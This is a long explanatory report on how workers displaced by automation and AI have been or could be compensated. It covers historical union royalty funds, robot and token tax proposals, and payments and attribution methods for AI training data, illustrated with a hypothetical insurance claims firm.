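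Ports on the East and Gulf coasts handled 179.8 million tons under the contract in 2024, according to USMX's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). At $2 a ton, the two royalties that supplement pay could have raised at most $360 million, or about $7.30 for each hour ILA members worked. The true amount is lower because some cargo is exempt and some is charged a reduced rate. During a dispute in 2012, employers said royalty payments had averaged about $15,500 per eligible worker in 2011. The ILA lists the return of "full container royalty funds" among its gains in the current contract.

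The rate per ton has never kept up with inflation. A dollar in 1960 bought about as much as ten dollars do now, so the original royalty has lost roughly nine-tenths of its value. Payments have held up because ports now handle far more containers. Dockworkers have therefore shared in the growth of the machine's output, which they would not have done under the Shapley value. But they share in it only while they remain on the docks, so a man who left in 1970 because there was no work has no claim on this year's royalties, while someone who joined decades later may qualify.

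New York's longshoremen also won a guaranteed income in a contract agreed in 1965. A man who had worked at least 700 hours in the year to March 1966 was entitled to pay for 1,600 hours a year, and for 2,080 hours a year from 1969. In return, the union accepted smaller work gangs.

Through these deals, dockworkers captured a large part of what containers saved. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, estimates that labour costs per ton in the port of New York and New Jersey would have fallen by 58 percent between 1966 and 1975 if all the productivity gains had gone into lower prices. Wages per ton fell by 45 percent after inflation, but labour costs including benefits fell by only 14 percent, or 33 percent on a different measure of inflation. Bridgman concludes that dockworkers took much of the gain as benefits, and that freight rates fell only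 after those benefits shrank. As the original men retired, employers phased out the compensation schemes, which new recruits couldn't join.

### Musicians and the record

In music, the people who made recordings were often not the people who lost work to them. By the early 1940s radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands, and musicians had no legal way to stop them. In 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, banned the union's members from making recordings.

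In 1943 and 1944, record companies gave way and agreed to pay a royalty on the records they sold into a union fund, which hired musicians to play free public concerts. A new labour law, the Taft-Hartley Act, forced them to stop paying at the end of 1947, so Petrillo called a second recording ban. After almost a year, the two sides agreed that an independent body, the Music Performance Trust Fund, would collect the royalties and hire the musicians.

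The fund's spending on concerts rose from $900,000 in the 1950 financial year to $7.37 million in 1970. By then it was hiring more than 300,000 musicians a year, whether or not they belonged to the union. It spent less than $25 per musician, enough to pay for an afternoon's performance in a park but not to replace a steady job in a radio station's orchestra. Musicians also didn't have to show that they had lost any work to records.

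Studio musicians objected because they played on the records, yet none of the royalties went specifically to them. Some on the West Coast left the union in protest. In 1964 the union and the record companies agreed to halve the payments for free concerts and give the other half directly to recording musicians.

The studio musicians made a contribution claim, and the original fund rested on a version of the loss claim, although it compensated musicians as a group. The musicians' union settled the dispute by splitting the money in half, without measuring how much a studio violinist had added or a dance hall violinist had lost. The same dispute could arise between the ten displaced claims handlers and the earlier ones whose files also trained the AI system.

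### Coal royalties and unemployed miners

Weir compared Bridges's agreement to the one that John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, had made with the coal companies. Lewis accepted machines in the mines, and from 1946 the companies paid a royalty on each ton of coal into a fund for miners' pensions and medical care. The royalty started at 5 cents a ton and reached 40 cents in 1952.

The fund's royalties came close to paying workers from a machine's output for as long as it ran. When a mechanical loader replaced several men, the fund kept collecting royalties on the coal it loaded. During the 1950s, the amount of coal dug per miner per day nearly doubled, and employment in soft-coal mining fell from more than 400,000 to under 200,000.

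The displaced miners did not keep their share. Coal output fell over the decade as railways and households switched to oil and gas, and some small companies stopped paying the royalty. In 1960 the fund's trustees withdrew medical care from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Soon afterwards they cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75, and in 1962 they ended benefits for miners whose employers had stopped paying. In eastern Kentucky, groups of miners protested by picketing from mine to mine.

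A royalty per ton gave the trustees a reason to cut off the unemployed. A mine that produced 1,000 tons a day owed the fund $400, whether it employed 150 miners or 80. If the mine dismissed 70 of its 150 miners, the fund had $2.67 a day for each of the 150, or $5 for each of the 80 who remained if it supported only them. The trustees of any fund with a fixed income face this choice, and they are tempted to drop the workers the machine displaced.

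### Kaiser Steel's formula

Kaiser Steel and the United Steelworkers tried to measure savings directly. During the 1959 national steel strike, Kaiser broke with the other steel companies and signed its own agreement with the union. The agreement set up a nine-member committee of company, union and public representatives to work out how employees could share in the company's progress and keep their jobs and incomes. The committee's plan took effect at Kaiser's plant in Fontana, California, in March 1963.

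Participating employees received 32.5 percent of any reduction in the cost of making a ton of steel, after adjustments for inflation and the price of materials. The committee chose 32.5 percent because labour had averaged that share of production costs over ten years. Suppose the adjusted standard cost was $100 a ton and the plant cut it to $95. The employees' share would be $1.63 a ton, or $162,500 on a month's output of 100,000 tons. The formula applied equally to savings from a new machine, harder work or less waste, so the committee never had to separate them.

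The plan had separate rules for workers who lost their jobs to new technology. Kaiser virtually guaranteed them other work or a place in an "employment reserve", and kept up their previous earnings. It would shrink the workforce only as people left. If the claims firm adopted the same plan, its remaining staff would share about $130,000 of the $400,000 saving, and the ten handlers would stay on the payroll until the firm found them other work. The firm would therefore save much less than $400,000 at first.

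Kaiser went from a $5.2 million loss in 1962 to an $11.3 million profit in 1963, though the plan was only one possible reason. In the first year, employees' gains averaged about 18 percent of standard wages, including money held in reserve to match pay rises elsewhere in the industry. Bonuses fell to about 5 percent in 1965, recovered to 18 percent in 1969, and dropped to zero in February 1971.

Workers tended to see a lower bonus as a pay cut, especially when they had worked as hard as before. Some of their colleagues still earned more under the old incentive system, which rewarded individuals or small groups. The share of workers in the plan fell from nearly 73 percent in 1965 to a little over 57 percent in 1970. Only one other steel company, a smaller one, adopted a similar plan.

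A more common arrangement, the Scanlon plan, compares a firm's payroll with the sales value of its output. If payroll used to be 40 percent of that value and falls to 35 percent, the difference goes into a bonus pool. The firm sets aside part of the pool for bad months, and employees get three quarters of the rest. Under this formula, a firm that replaces ten people with a machine can end up paying part of their old wages to the colleagues who remain.

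### A fixed sum for named workers

Armour, a meatpacking company, spent money on the displaced workers themselves but didn't tie the amount to output. It had closed nine plants in the late 1950s and planned to close six more, largely because smaller rivals in rural areas used newer methods and paid non-union wages. In 1959 Armour put $500,000 into an automation fund under a committee of company and union representatives with a neutral chairman. The committee knew whom to help because the company was closing whole plants.

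The committee found that helping displaced workers was harder than identifying them. When the Fort Worth plant closed in 1962, three of about 800 eligible workers moved permanently to other plants. Those who moved gave up severance pay averaging $2,840, and many didn't want to leave their communities. The committee later let workers try a new plant for a few months, then return home and collect their severance pay. At Sioux City in 1963, 183 of about 1,040 eligible workers moved permanently.

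Workers fared better in Omaha, where 1,600 people lost their jobs in 1968. About 500 transferred or took pensions, and another 500 found work locally without claiming unemployment benefits. But many former Armour workers found no job or earned less than before, and the union concluded that the fund had protected only a small proportion of them.

### What made the payments possible

| Scheme | What set the amount | Who received it |
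|---|---|---|
| Pacific docks, 1960 | A fixed annual sum | Men fully registered in 1960 |
| East Coast royalties | Tons of container cargo that union members didn't pack | Eligible dockworkers still covered by the contract |
| Music fund | Records sold | Musicians hired for free concerts and, after 1964, studio players |
| Coal fund | Tons of coal | Miners and pensioners who met the trustees' rules |
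| Kaiser Steel | A measured fall in the cost of a ton of steel | Employees who joined the plan |
| Armour | A fixed sum | Workers at plants that closed |

Companies already counted tons and records to bill their customers, so a royalty on them needed little extra measurement. The Pacific employers' productivity study had to establish how fast the same work would have gone under the old methods, but could not. An insurer could just as easily pay a dollar for every claim that an AI system settles, but it would have to negotiate the amount, because the number of claims wouldn't measure how much of their value came from the system.

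Most of the schemes also needed a closed list of workers. Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, describes how New York had required longshoremen to register since 1953 and removed those who seldom worked. The port's workforce fell from 51,282 in 1951–52 to 27,134 ten years later. The closed list made it affordable to guarantee each regular man a year's pay, but it left out the people with the least secure work. In Charleston, Mobile and two other southern ports, more than three quarters of longshoremen worked under 700 hours a year, and more than half worked under 100. Employers there could not have guaranteed a full year's pay to everyone who sometimes turned up.

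The unions could also stop production. Musicians refused to record, and dockworkers refused to handle containers. Bridgman notes that shippers had few alternatives, because one union represented the dockworkers on each coast and nobody could easily build a rival port nearby. Armour's unions had less leverage because non-union plants could supply the same customers, which may help explain why its fund was so small.

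East Coast dockworkers still have this power. In October 2024 they closed the ports for three days, and their current contract bars fully automated terminals until September 2030. An employer who introduces technology in breach of the contract must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund.

Few American claims handlers belong to a union, and an AI system can settle claims from anywhere. Handlers might still bargain over the system's introduction while the firm needs them to prepare files, check the first results and deal with mistakes. The longshoremen made their agreement in 1960, when employers couldn't load a ship without them. Once the system can settle claims alone and the firm has dismissed all ten handlers, they can no longer bargain by withholding their work.

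## What do robot and token taxes measure, and whom do they pay?

A government can tax automation even when the displaced workers have no bargaining power. Different proposals would base the tax on machines, the wages people would have earned, dismissals, AI use or profits. None of these measures tracks displacement closely, and most proposals would not reserve the revenue for the displaced workers.

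### One firm under five taxes

Suppose a government wants to collect $40,000 a year from the claims firm, a tenth of what it saves by replacing its ten handlers. Any of five taxes could raise that amount:

1. a tax on machines, at $40,000 for each AI system;
2. a tax on imputed wages, at 6.67 percent of the $600,000 that people would have earned for the same work, an approach that the Swiss tax lawyer Xavier Oberson has proposed for robots;
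3. a tax on dismissals, at $4,000 for each worker;
4. a tax on AI use, at 20 percent of the $200,000 that the firm pays for its system;
5. a tax on profits, at 10 percent of the $400,000 increase.

The bills stop matching as soon as the firm behaves differently.

| What the firm does | Machines | Imputed wages | Dismissals | AI use | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses ten handlers and uses the system | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
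| Uses the system and doesn't replace ten handlers who leave | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Dismisses ten handlers after the licence fee halves | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Keeps its handlers and uses the system for new work that would have needed ten more | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loses a client and dismisses ten handlers without buying any AI | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

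The fourth row assumes that the new work brings in $600,000 in fees, and the fifth that the lost client paid the same amount.

A tax that tracked displacement would apply in the first three rows and not in the last two. Four of the taxes charge the firm as much for expanding as for dismissing its handlers. The tax on dismissals tracks displacement more closely, but the firm can avoid it by not replacing workers who leave. It also penalises the firm for dismissals caused by losing a client, unless an official investigates why the jobs disappeared, as officials did for imports under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Even the fourth row is uncertain, because the firm may have won its new work from a rival that then dismissed people.

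A count of machines also depends on how the supplier packages its software. If it sells the same system as ten separate agents, the firm's bill rises to $400,000. Imputing wages avoids that problem but requires estimating what people would have earned, which gets harder once nobody does the job. Suppose an upgraded system checks every file ten times for signs of fraud. People would have charged $6 million for that much reading, three times the firm's income, so the firm would never have hired them to do it.

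### Does the tax system already favour machines?

One argument for a robot tax is that governments tax workers more heavily than the machines that compete with them. In the United States, an employer pays payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and owes nothing similar on a software licence. It can also usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argues that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Pringle reports in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026).

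Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 percent in the 2010s. They estimated that the rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent, and fell to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $120. With a 30 percent tax on labour and a 5 percent tax on machines, the worker costs the firm $130 and the machine $126. The firm chooses the machine, even though it uses more resources. Either a robot tax or a lower tax on labour could correct this. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) suggests replacing federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, with a broad tax on consumption. That would help people who have jobs, but an unemployed handler pays no payroll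 tax, so she would gain nothing from the cut and would still pay the new tax when she shopped.

A government can also narrow the gap by giving less help to firms that buy machines. South Korea did this in 2017, when it reduced an existing tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. A company that spent $1 million on robots got up to $20,000 less from the credit, but it owed no new tax on the robots. For this reason, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts "robot tax" in quotation marks when discussing the policy, though many articles have described South Korea as the first country to tax robots. The change also created no fund for displaced workers.

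### How large should a robot tax be?

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) justifies a robot tax by its effect on inequality. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose their skills before they start work, so routine workers can't switch when robots become cheap. A robot tax slows the replacement of routine workers and keeps the wage gap between the two groups smaller. Income tax does this less efficiently, because the government sees what people earn but not which type of worker they are. If it taxed high incomes too heavily, non-routine workers would choose to earn less.

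Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a government should tax robots only until today's routine workers retire, because younger people will have chosen their skills knowing about the robots. The tax would therefore end after a few decades, even if the robots kept running. It would help mainly by supporting the wages of people who still had routine jobs.

Economists who have estimated the best rate have usually found it to be small. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive formulas that use evidence on how a technology changes wages at different income levels. The tax should balance the benefit of a more equal wage distribution against the cost of making firms use less efficient methods. Given current US income taxes, the best rate is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*

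A tax of that size would not have saved the handlers' jobs. A firm automates a job if:

(1 + τ) × *c* < *w*

Here *w* is the worker's annual cost, *c* is the annual cost of the machine, and τ is the tax rate. With *w* at $60,000 and *c* at $20,000, the tax would have to exceed 200 percent to stop the firm from switching. A tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of the licence fee would raise $2,000 to $7,400 a year, or $200 to $740 per handler. Such a low rate changes a firm's decision only if the worker and the machine cost nearly the same.

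The models disagree about how the tax should change over time. Costinot and Werning find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality increases. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* describes a model by Thümmel in which the government should subsidise robots at first, then tax them once they become cheap and inequality widens. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), the best robot tax is zero in the baseline case. That result applies to the economy after it has adjusted, so it doesn't rule out a temporary tax to help people who lose out during the adjustment.

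### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue for a much larger tax, and their reason doesn't depend on concern for workers. In their model, a firm keeps the whole saving *s* from each job it automates but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost demand ℓ, where *N* is the number of firms.

A firm automates its easiest jobs first, and each further job is harder to hand over. If it has already automated a share α of its jobs, integrating the next one costs *k*α, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The firm stops when this cost, plus its own share of the lost sales, equals the saving. This gives two different results:

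Share of jobs that each firm automates = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

Share that would maximise the firms' combined profit = (*s* − ℓ) / *k*

For the handlers, *s* is $40,000 and ℓ is $14,250 if they spend half their income in the sector. Suppose there are ten firms and *k* is $50,000. Each firm then automates 77 percent of its claims jobs, although the firms' combined profit would be highest at 51.5 percent. A firm with ten handlers replaces about eight of them instead of five. It gains about $50,000 a year from automation, but would have gained $66,000 if every firm had automated only 51.5 percent. A firm that automated less on its own would not get this larger gain, because it would give up savings and still lose customers when its rivals laid off workers.

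The remedy is a tax on each automated job, equal to the lost sales that fall on other firms:

τ = ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*)

Here the tax is $12,825 per job, and it reduces automation to 51.5 percent. The tax measures the harm to rival firms rather than to displaced handlers. The average displaced handler loses $28,500 a year, so the tax is less than half of what would fully compensate her.

A government could return the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums. Each firm would then gain the full $66,000, and the handlers would get nothing. If the government paid the handlers instead, each would get $12,825. They would spend some of it in the sector, which would reduce both the fall in demand and the tax needed to correct it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue on workers, through a mixture of temporary payments and retraining.

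They compare the tax with five other remedies:

| Remedy | Does it reduce excess automation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Partly | Displaced workers who earn more also spend more |
| Universal basic income | No | Everyone gets the same payment however much a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | No | It takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same |
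| Shares for workers | Partly | Workers spend some of the profits in the sector, but not all |
| Agreement among firms | Only if every firm joins | Each firm gains by breaking it |

This table covers only excess automation. A basic income does not reduce it, but would help a displaced handler more than a tax whose revenue went back to the firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they leave out such benefits, as well as administrative costs.

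The size of the tax also depends heavily on where workers spend their money. If the handlers spend 2 percent of their income in the sector rather than 50 percent, the tax falls from $12,825 to $513. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. That could matter in a slump, although a government could also support demand by lowering interest rates or spending more. They also accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which their model predicts falling profits.

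The tax authority would have to know how many jobs each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records and compulsory reports, but the experience with New York's employers shows that such reports may reveal little. An imprecise tax could still help, since even a rough correction removes much of the loss in the model.

### When wage losses exceed growth

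Growth from AI may not be enough to compensate the people it harms. Jackson and Kanik's formulas show this in a simple case with two groups of equal size, each earning $50 in a $100 economy. One group does work that AI can also do. The other builds AI and works alongside it. When AI becomes twice as productive as it was when firms first adopted it, the following happens:

| | Before | After | Change |
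|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of workers whom AI can replace | $50.00 | $35.40 | −$14.60 |
| Pay of workers who build AI | $50.00 | $70.70 | +$20.70 |
| Total output | $100.00 | $106.10 | +$6.10 |

The first group loses more than twice as much as the economy gains. If the government gave them all of the growth, they would still be $8.50 short, so it would also have to take some of the income that has moved to the second group. A tax of about 21 percent on the second group's pay would cover the first group's whole loss and leave the second group with $56.10, more than it earned before AI arrived.

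The necessary rate peaks at 25 percent, when AI is four times as productive as at the start. It then falls because the winners' pay grows faster than the losses. Compensation is therefore hardest to fund in the early and middle stages.

Taxing only an AI company's profits would work even less well at first. Jackson and Kanik also model a monopoly that sells AI, and find that its early profits are too small to cover the wage losses. In one simulation, profits cover the losses only once AI is nearly six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. They favour taxing people's gains instead of AI itself, because a tax on AI would reduce output. But they assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax rate, so their model leaves out the output lost if income tax leads people to work less.

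### The case for a token tax

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the most detailed case for a token tax, which would be a percentage of what customers pay for tokens. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 a customer spends on tokens. The company would owe the tax in the customer's country, so countries without their own AI companies could also collect it.

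Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. They follow Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which studies how governments could keep raising revenue as labour income shrinks. Taxing a firm's inputs would discourage investment, but under this exemption the claims firm would owe nothing for the system that replaced its handlers, while someone who used a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to raise revenue with little harm to growth, but it removes most of the link between the tax and displacement.

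Collecting the tax would require a reliable count of tokens. AI models split text into tokens in different ways, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Only the AI company can see the whole process, so it could report fewer tokens than it used. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported number with its own records.
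2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount for that type of model and language.
3. If that also fails, auditors inspect the model's internal workings.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages require solving technical problems that remain open, so for now auditors would need the inside access that AI companies most want to avoid giving. A firm could also escape the checks by running a freely available model on its own computers. To detect this, they suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would be a large undertaking just to enforce a sales tax.

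They prefer tokens to computing power as a base because tokens track the work done more closely. If a more efficient model writes the same website with half the computation, a tax on computation falls by half, while the number of tokens stays the same. But a token tax has this advantage only if it charges a fixed amount per token. The percentage tax they propose would still fall by half if the company halved its price.

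*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* points out that a fixed charge per token becomes a higher tax rate as token prices fall, and it cites an estimate that they have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. Suppose a government charges $1 per million tokens when a million tokens cost $10, a tax of 10 percent. After a year at that rate of decline, they would cost 5 cents and the tax would be 2,000 percent. The paper recommends taxing AI companies' revenue instead, because the companies can redefine a token more easily than a sale.

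### Where the revenue would go

In 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill that combines the two approaches. Osmonbekov reports that large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would fund new jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

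If the claims firm's supplier is large enough to owe the tax, it pays $6,000 on the $200,000 licence, or $600 for each displaced handler. Any of the three handlers without work might get one of the new jobs, but so might somebody whose shop had closed. The seven in lower-paid work would get no payment for their lost wages. Because they have jobs, their losses wouldn't raise the unemployment rate or the tax, whereas a recession unrelated to AI would raise both.

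Casar argues in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that a tax on AI should fund new jobs as fast as AI eliminates old ones, at a rate the government can adjust to meet that goal. He compares this to the fee, adjusted every quarter, that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poorer households. His plan offers work to unemployed people whatever the reason they lost their jobs, so it doesn't need to test whether AI caused each job loss.

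In October 2025, before proposing his AI fund, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report calling for a robot tax on large companies. The revenue would go to workers harmed by AI, which comes closer to paying displaced workers than the fund does, but an official would still have to decide who those workers were. The report warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, a figure that Sanders's staff produced by asking ChatGPT which jobs were vulnerable.

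Gates would tax tokens and robots, partly to slow the replacement of workers and partly to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. In an August 2026 essay that Pringle quotes, he wrote that help should reach people who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or wages fall, and the places where losses are concentrated. His proposal covers more kinds of displacement than most, including lower pay, which is especially hard to trace to AI.

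| Proposal | What it taxes | Where the money goes | Would identified displaced workers get any? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and colleagues | Final customers' spending on tokens | Governments where the customers live | Not unless a government chose to pay them |
| Casar's bill | Token value or AI revenue | Job creation | Only those who took one of the jobs |
| Sanders's 2025 report | Large companies' automation | Workers harmed by AI | Yes, if officials could identify them |
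| Gates's 2026 essay | Tokens and robots | Retraining and the safety net | Yes, along with other people and places |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Jobs automated | Preferably payments and retraining | Yes, under that option |

Many supporters of these taxes also worry about public revenue. The US government will collect about $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI moved a lot of income from wages to profits, the government would need to replace some of the lost payroll tax revenue to keep paying for existing programmes. A new tax could then raise billions without giving displaced workers anything extra.

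ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, opposes changing the tax base in advance and favours training and help with the transition, because it expects most displaced workers to find new jobs. Even if ITIF is right about total employment, the seven handlers who found new jobs still lost $15,000 a year each.

### What counts as a robot or a token?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked in an interview with Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" He raised the same objection to tokens, and argued that existing taxes on income and consumption can already cover income from AI. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the corporate income tax already fails to tax large multinationals properly, so governments need something new.

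Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, suggests giving robots a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that governments can tax the value they add. This would settle who owes the tax, but an official would still have to decide what counts as one robot and how much value each one adds.

Casar proposes measuring both tokens and computing power, so that a company gains less by manipulating one of them. Electricity is easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But meter readings don't show whether the electricity was used for AI or video streaming, or whether an AI system replaces claims handlers or helps them.

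### Taxing helpful uses

The economist Robert Seamans objected to Gates's first robot-tax proposal in 2017, arguing that some robots make workers more productive, so taxing them could reduce hiring and wage growth. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the idea "protectionism against progress". Gates now replies that a richer society can tolerate "a little inefficiency" to keep people in work. Casar welcomes slower adoption by big companies because it would give workers more time to adapt.

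Gates also wants to exempt "purely beneficial" uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. These uses are hard to separate from the ones he would tax, because AI often makes a service cheaper by replacing the people who provided it. A hospital that uses AI to process its bills may be able to charge patients less and dismiss its billing clerks. Both an exemption for medicine and a tax on replacing workers would apply to that system.

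Irwin and colleagues would instead exempt small companies and delay the tax until AI produces very large profits or growth. That would protect early experiments, but workers who lost their jobs before the tax began would get nothing from it.

### Moving the work abroad

An AI company can move its computers or headquarters to a country with lower taxes. A token tax is harder to avoid this way than a tax on data centres, because the company owes it wherever its customers are. Foreign governments may still retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its technology companies' digital services, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce token taxes together to make such threats less effective. Casar rejects the argument that taxes would help China win a technological race, because he thinks workers in both countries would lose from the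 race.

The customers can move work abroad too. If the tax on the claims firm's AI system exceeds $150,000 a year, the $350,000 contractor abroad becomes the cheapest option. The handlers still lose their jobs, and the government collects nothing. Raising the tax further can't save their jobs, because the contractor would still cost less than they do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or a border tax, like those some governments use for carbon. A border tax on claims services would have to cover work done abroad by both people and AI. If it covered only AI, the contractor could say its own staff had settled the claims, and customs officials would have no shipment to inspect.

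## Do payments for training data reach the people who lost work?

Payments for training data reach few of the people who lose work to AI. Most of the money goes to publishers and online platforms that own large collections of text, music or pictures, and payments under the main schemes don't depend on whether the recipient has lost income. Supporters of a data dividend rely on the contribution claim, so they don't have to show why anyone lost a job. But to pay people in proportion to their contributions, they have to measure how much each person's data improved a model.

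### From data as labour to a data dividend

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed paying people for their data in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* He and the economist Glen Weyl were among the co-authors of *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which objected that technology companies treat data as capital gathered by observing willing users. The paper argued that this hides users' part in creating the data, gives them little reason to supply more, and distributes the gains unequally. It suggested that competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could make the dominant companies pay. Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner made a similar case in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*.

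In an article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Lanier and Weyl thought that paying for data might provide income "in a world where many traditional occupations no longer exist". They meant a new source of income for the public, and did not propose matching each payment to a lost job.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California took up the idea in a speech to legislators in February 2019. "Your data has value and it belongs to you," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California*. He had asked his staff to develop a data dividend for Californians but gave no hint whether it would be a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else, according to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*. The state never introduced a data dividend.

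### What AI companies pay for data

AI companies have since started paying for some data, mostly under private contracts. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) collects the public details of deals made since 2020. Only 7 of the 24 major deals pay the people who created the data.

| Source of the data | Amount | What the creators get |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 a title | Half, or $2,500 |
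| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 a track | A payment for each track |
| *Le Monde* articles | Not listed | 25 percent of the revenue, for journalists |
| News Corp articles | Over $250 million in five years | Nothing for journalists |
| Reddit posts, licensed to Google | $60 million a year | Nothing for users |

A musician with a 12-track album would earn €24 at most. Reddit has more than 100 million daily users, so an equal split of Google's payment would give each less than 60 cents a year. *Le Monde*'s journalists got their share because their union bargained for it.

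In the largest known payment to authors, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle legal claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement covers about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, and authors often share this money with their publishers. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal, so Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books, and the amount didn't depend on how much any book had improved its model. Authors didn't need to have lost work to claim, and could do so even if their sales were rising. A copywriter who had lost every client to AI could claim only if she had written one of the books.

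Copyright law keeps most employees out of such deals. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work. If the claims firm licensed ten years of files to the AI supplier, the firm would collect the fee, and the forty handlers who wrote the files would get nothing unless their contracts gave them a share.

Some companies pay individuals directly. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, has a Contributor Fund that shares revenue with people whose pictures it uses to train AI. Mercor, which has revenue of about $450 million a year, pays experts by the hour to create new training material. A lawyer who does this work is paid for extra hours, and may never lose a client to the model she helps train.

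### How to estimate what one contributor added

To pay contributors according to how much their data affected the model, a developer needs to know how the model would have turned out without each person's data. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The developer trains the model on all the data, trains it again without one person's files, and compares the two models.

Suppose the claims model decides 90 percent of test cases correctly when trained on all forty handlers' files, and 89.9 percent when one handler's files are left out. Her files seem to have added a tenth of a percentage point. But two training runs on identical files could differ by more than that because of chance factors such as the order of the files. If the handlers wrote similar files, leaving out any one handler's might change nothing, even though the model would be useless if all forty handlers' files were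 removed.

Data Shapley deals with this overlap by applying the Shapley value to training data, so that people with similar files share the credit. An exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible group of contributors, and forty handlers can form about 1.1 trillion groups. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a common shortcut. The developer puts the contributors in a random order, adds their data one at a time, and records how much each addition improves the model. Later additions usually improve it less, so once the improvements become negligible, the developer counts the rest as zero. The developer repeats this with other orders. A hundred orders of forty handlers could still take 4,000 training runs, and a single run of a leading model costs many millions of dollars.

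Influence functions avoid retraining. They use gradients, which show how small changes to a model's internal settings, or parameters, would change its error on a particular piece of text. The influence of a training document *d* on the answer to a question *q* is roughly:

Influence = *g*(*q*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(*d*)

Here *g*(*q*) and *g*(*d*) are the gradients for the question and the document, and *H* describes how gradients change as the parameters change. A large positive result means learning from the document helped the model answer the question. *H* is too large to calculate in full for a big model, so researchers approximate it.

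The newest methods keep score while the model trains. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, use the fact that a model learns in many small steps, adjusting its parameters after each batch of documents. At each step, a document's credit for reducing the error on *q* is approximately:

Credit = η × [*g*(*q*) · *g*(*d*)]

The factor η sets the size of the step, and the dot stands for a product that is large when the two gradients point the same way. A document's total credit is the sum of its credits over all the steps that used it. This calculation added almost nothing to the training time, but a more exact version, which also divides credit among near-identical documents, roughly doubled it.

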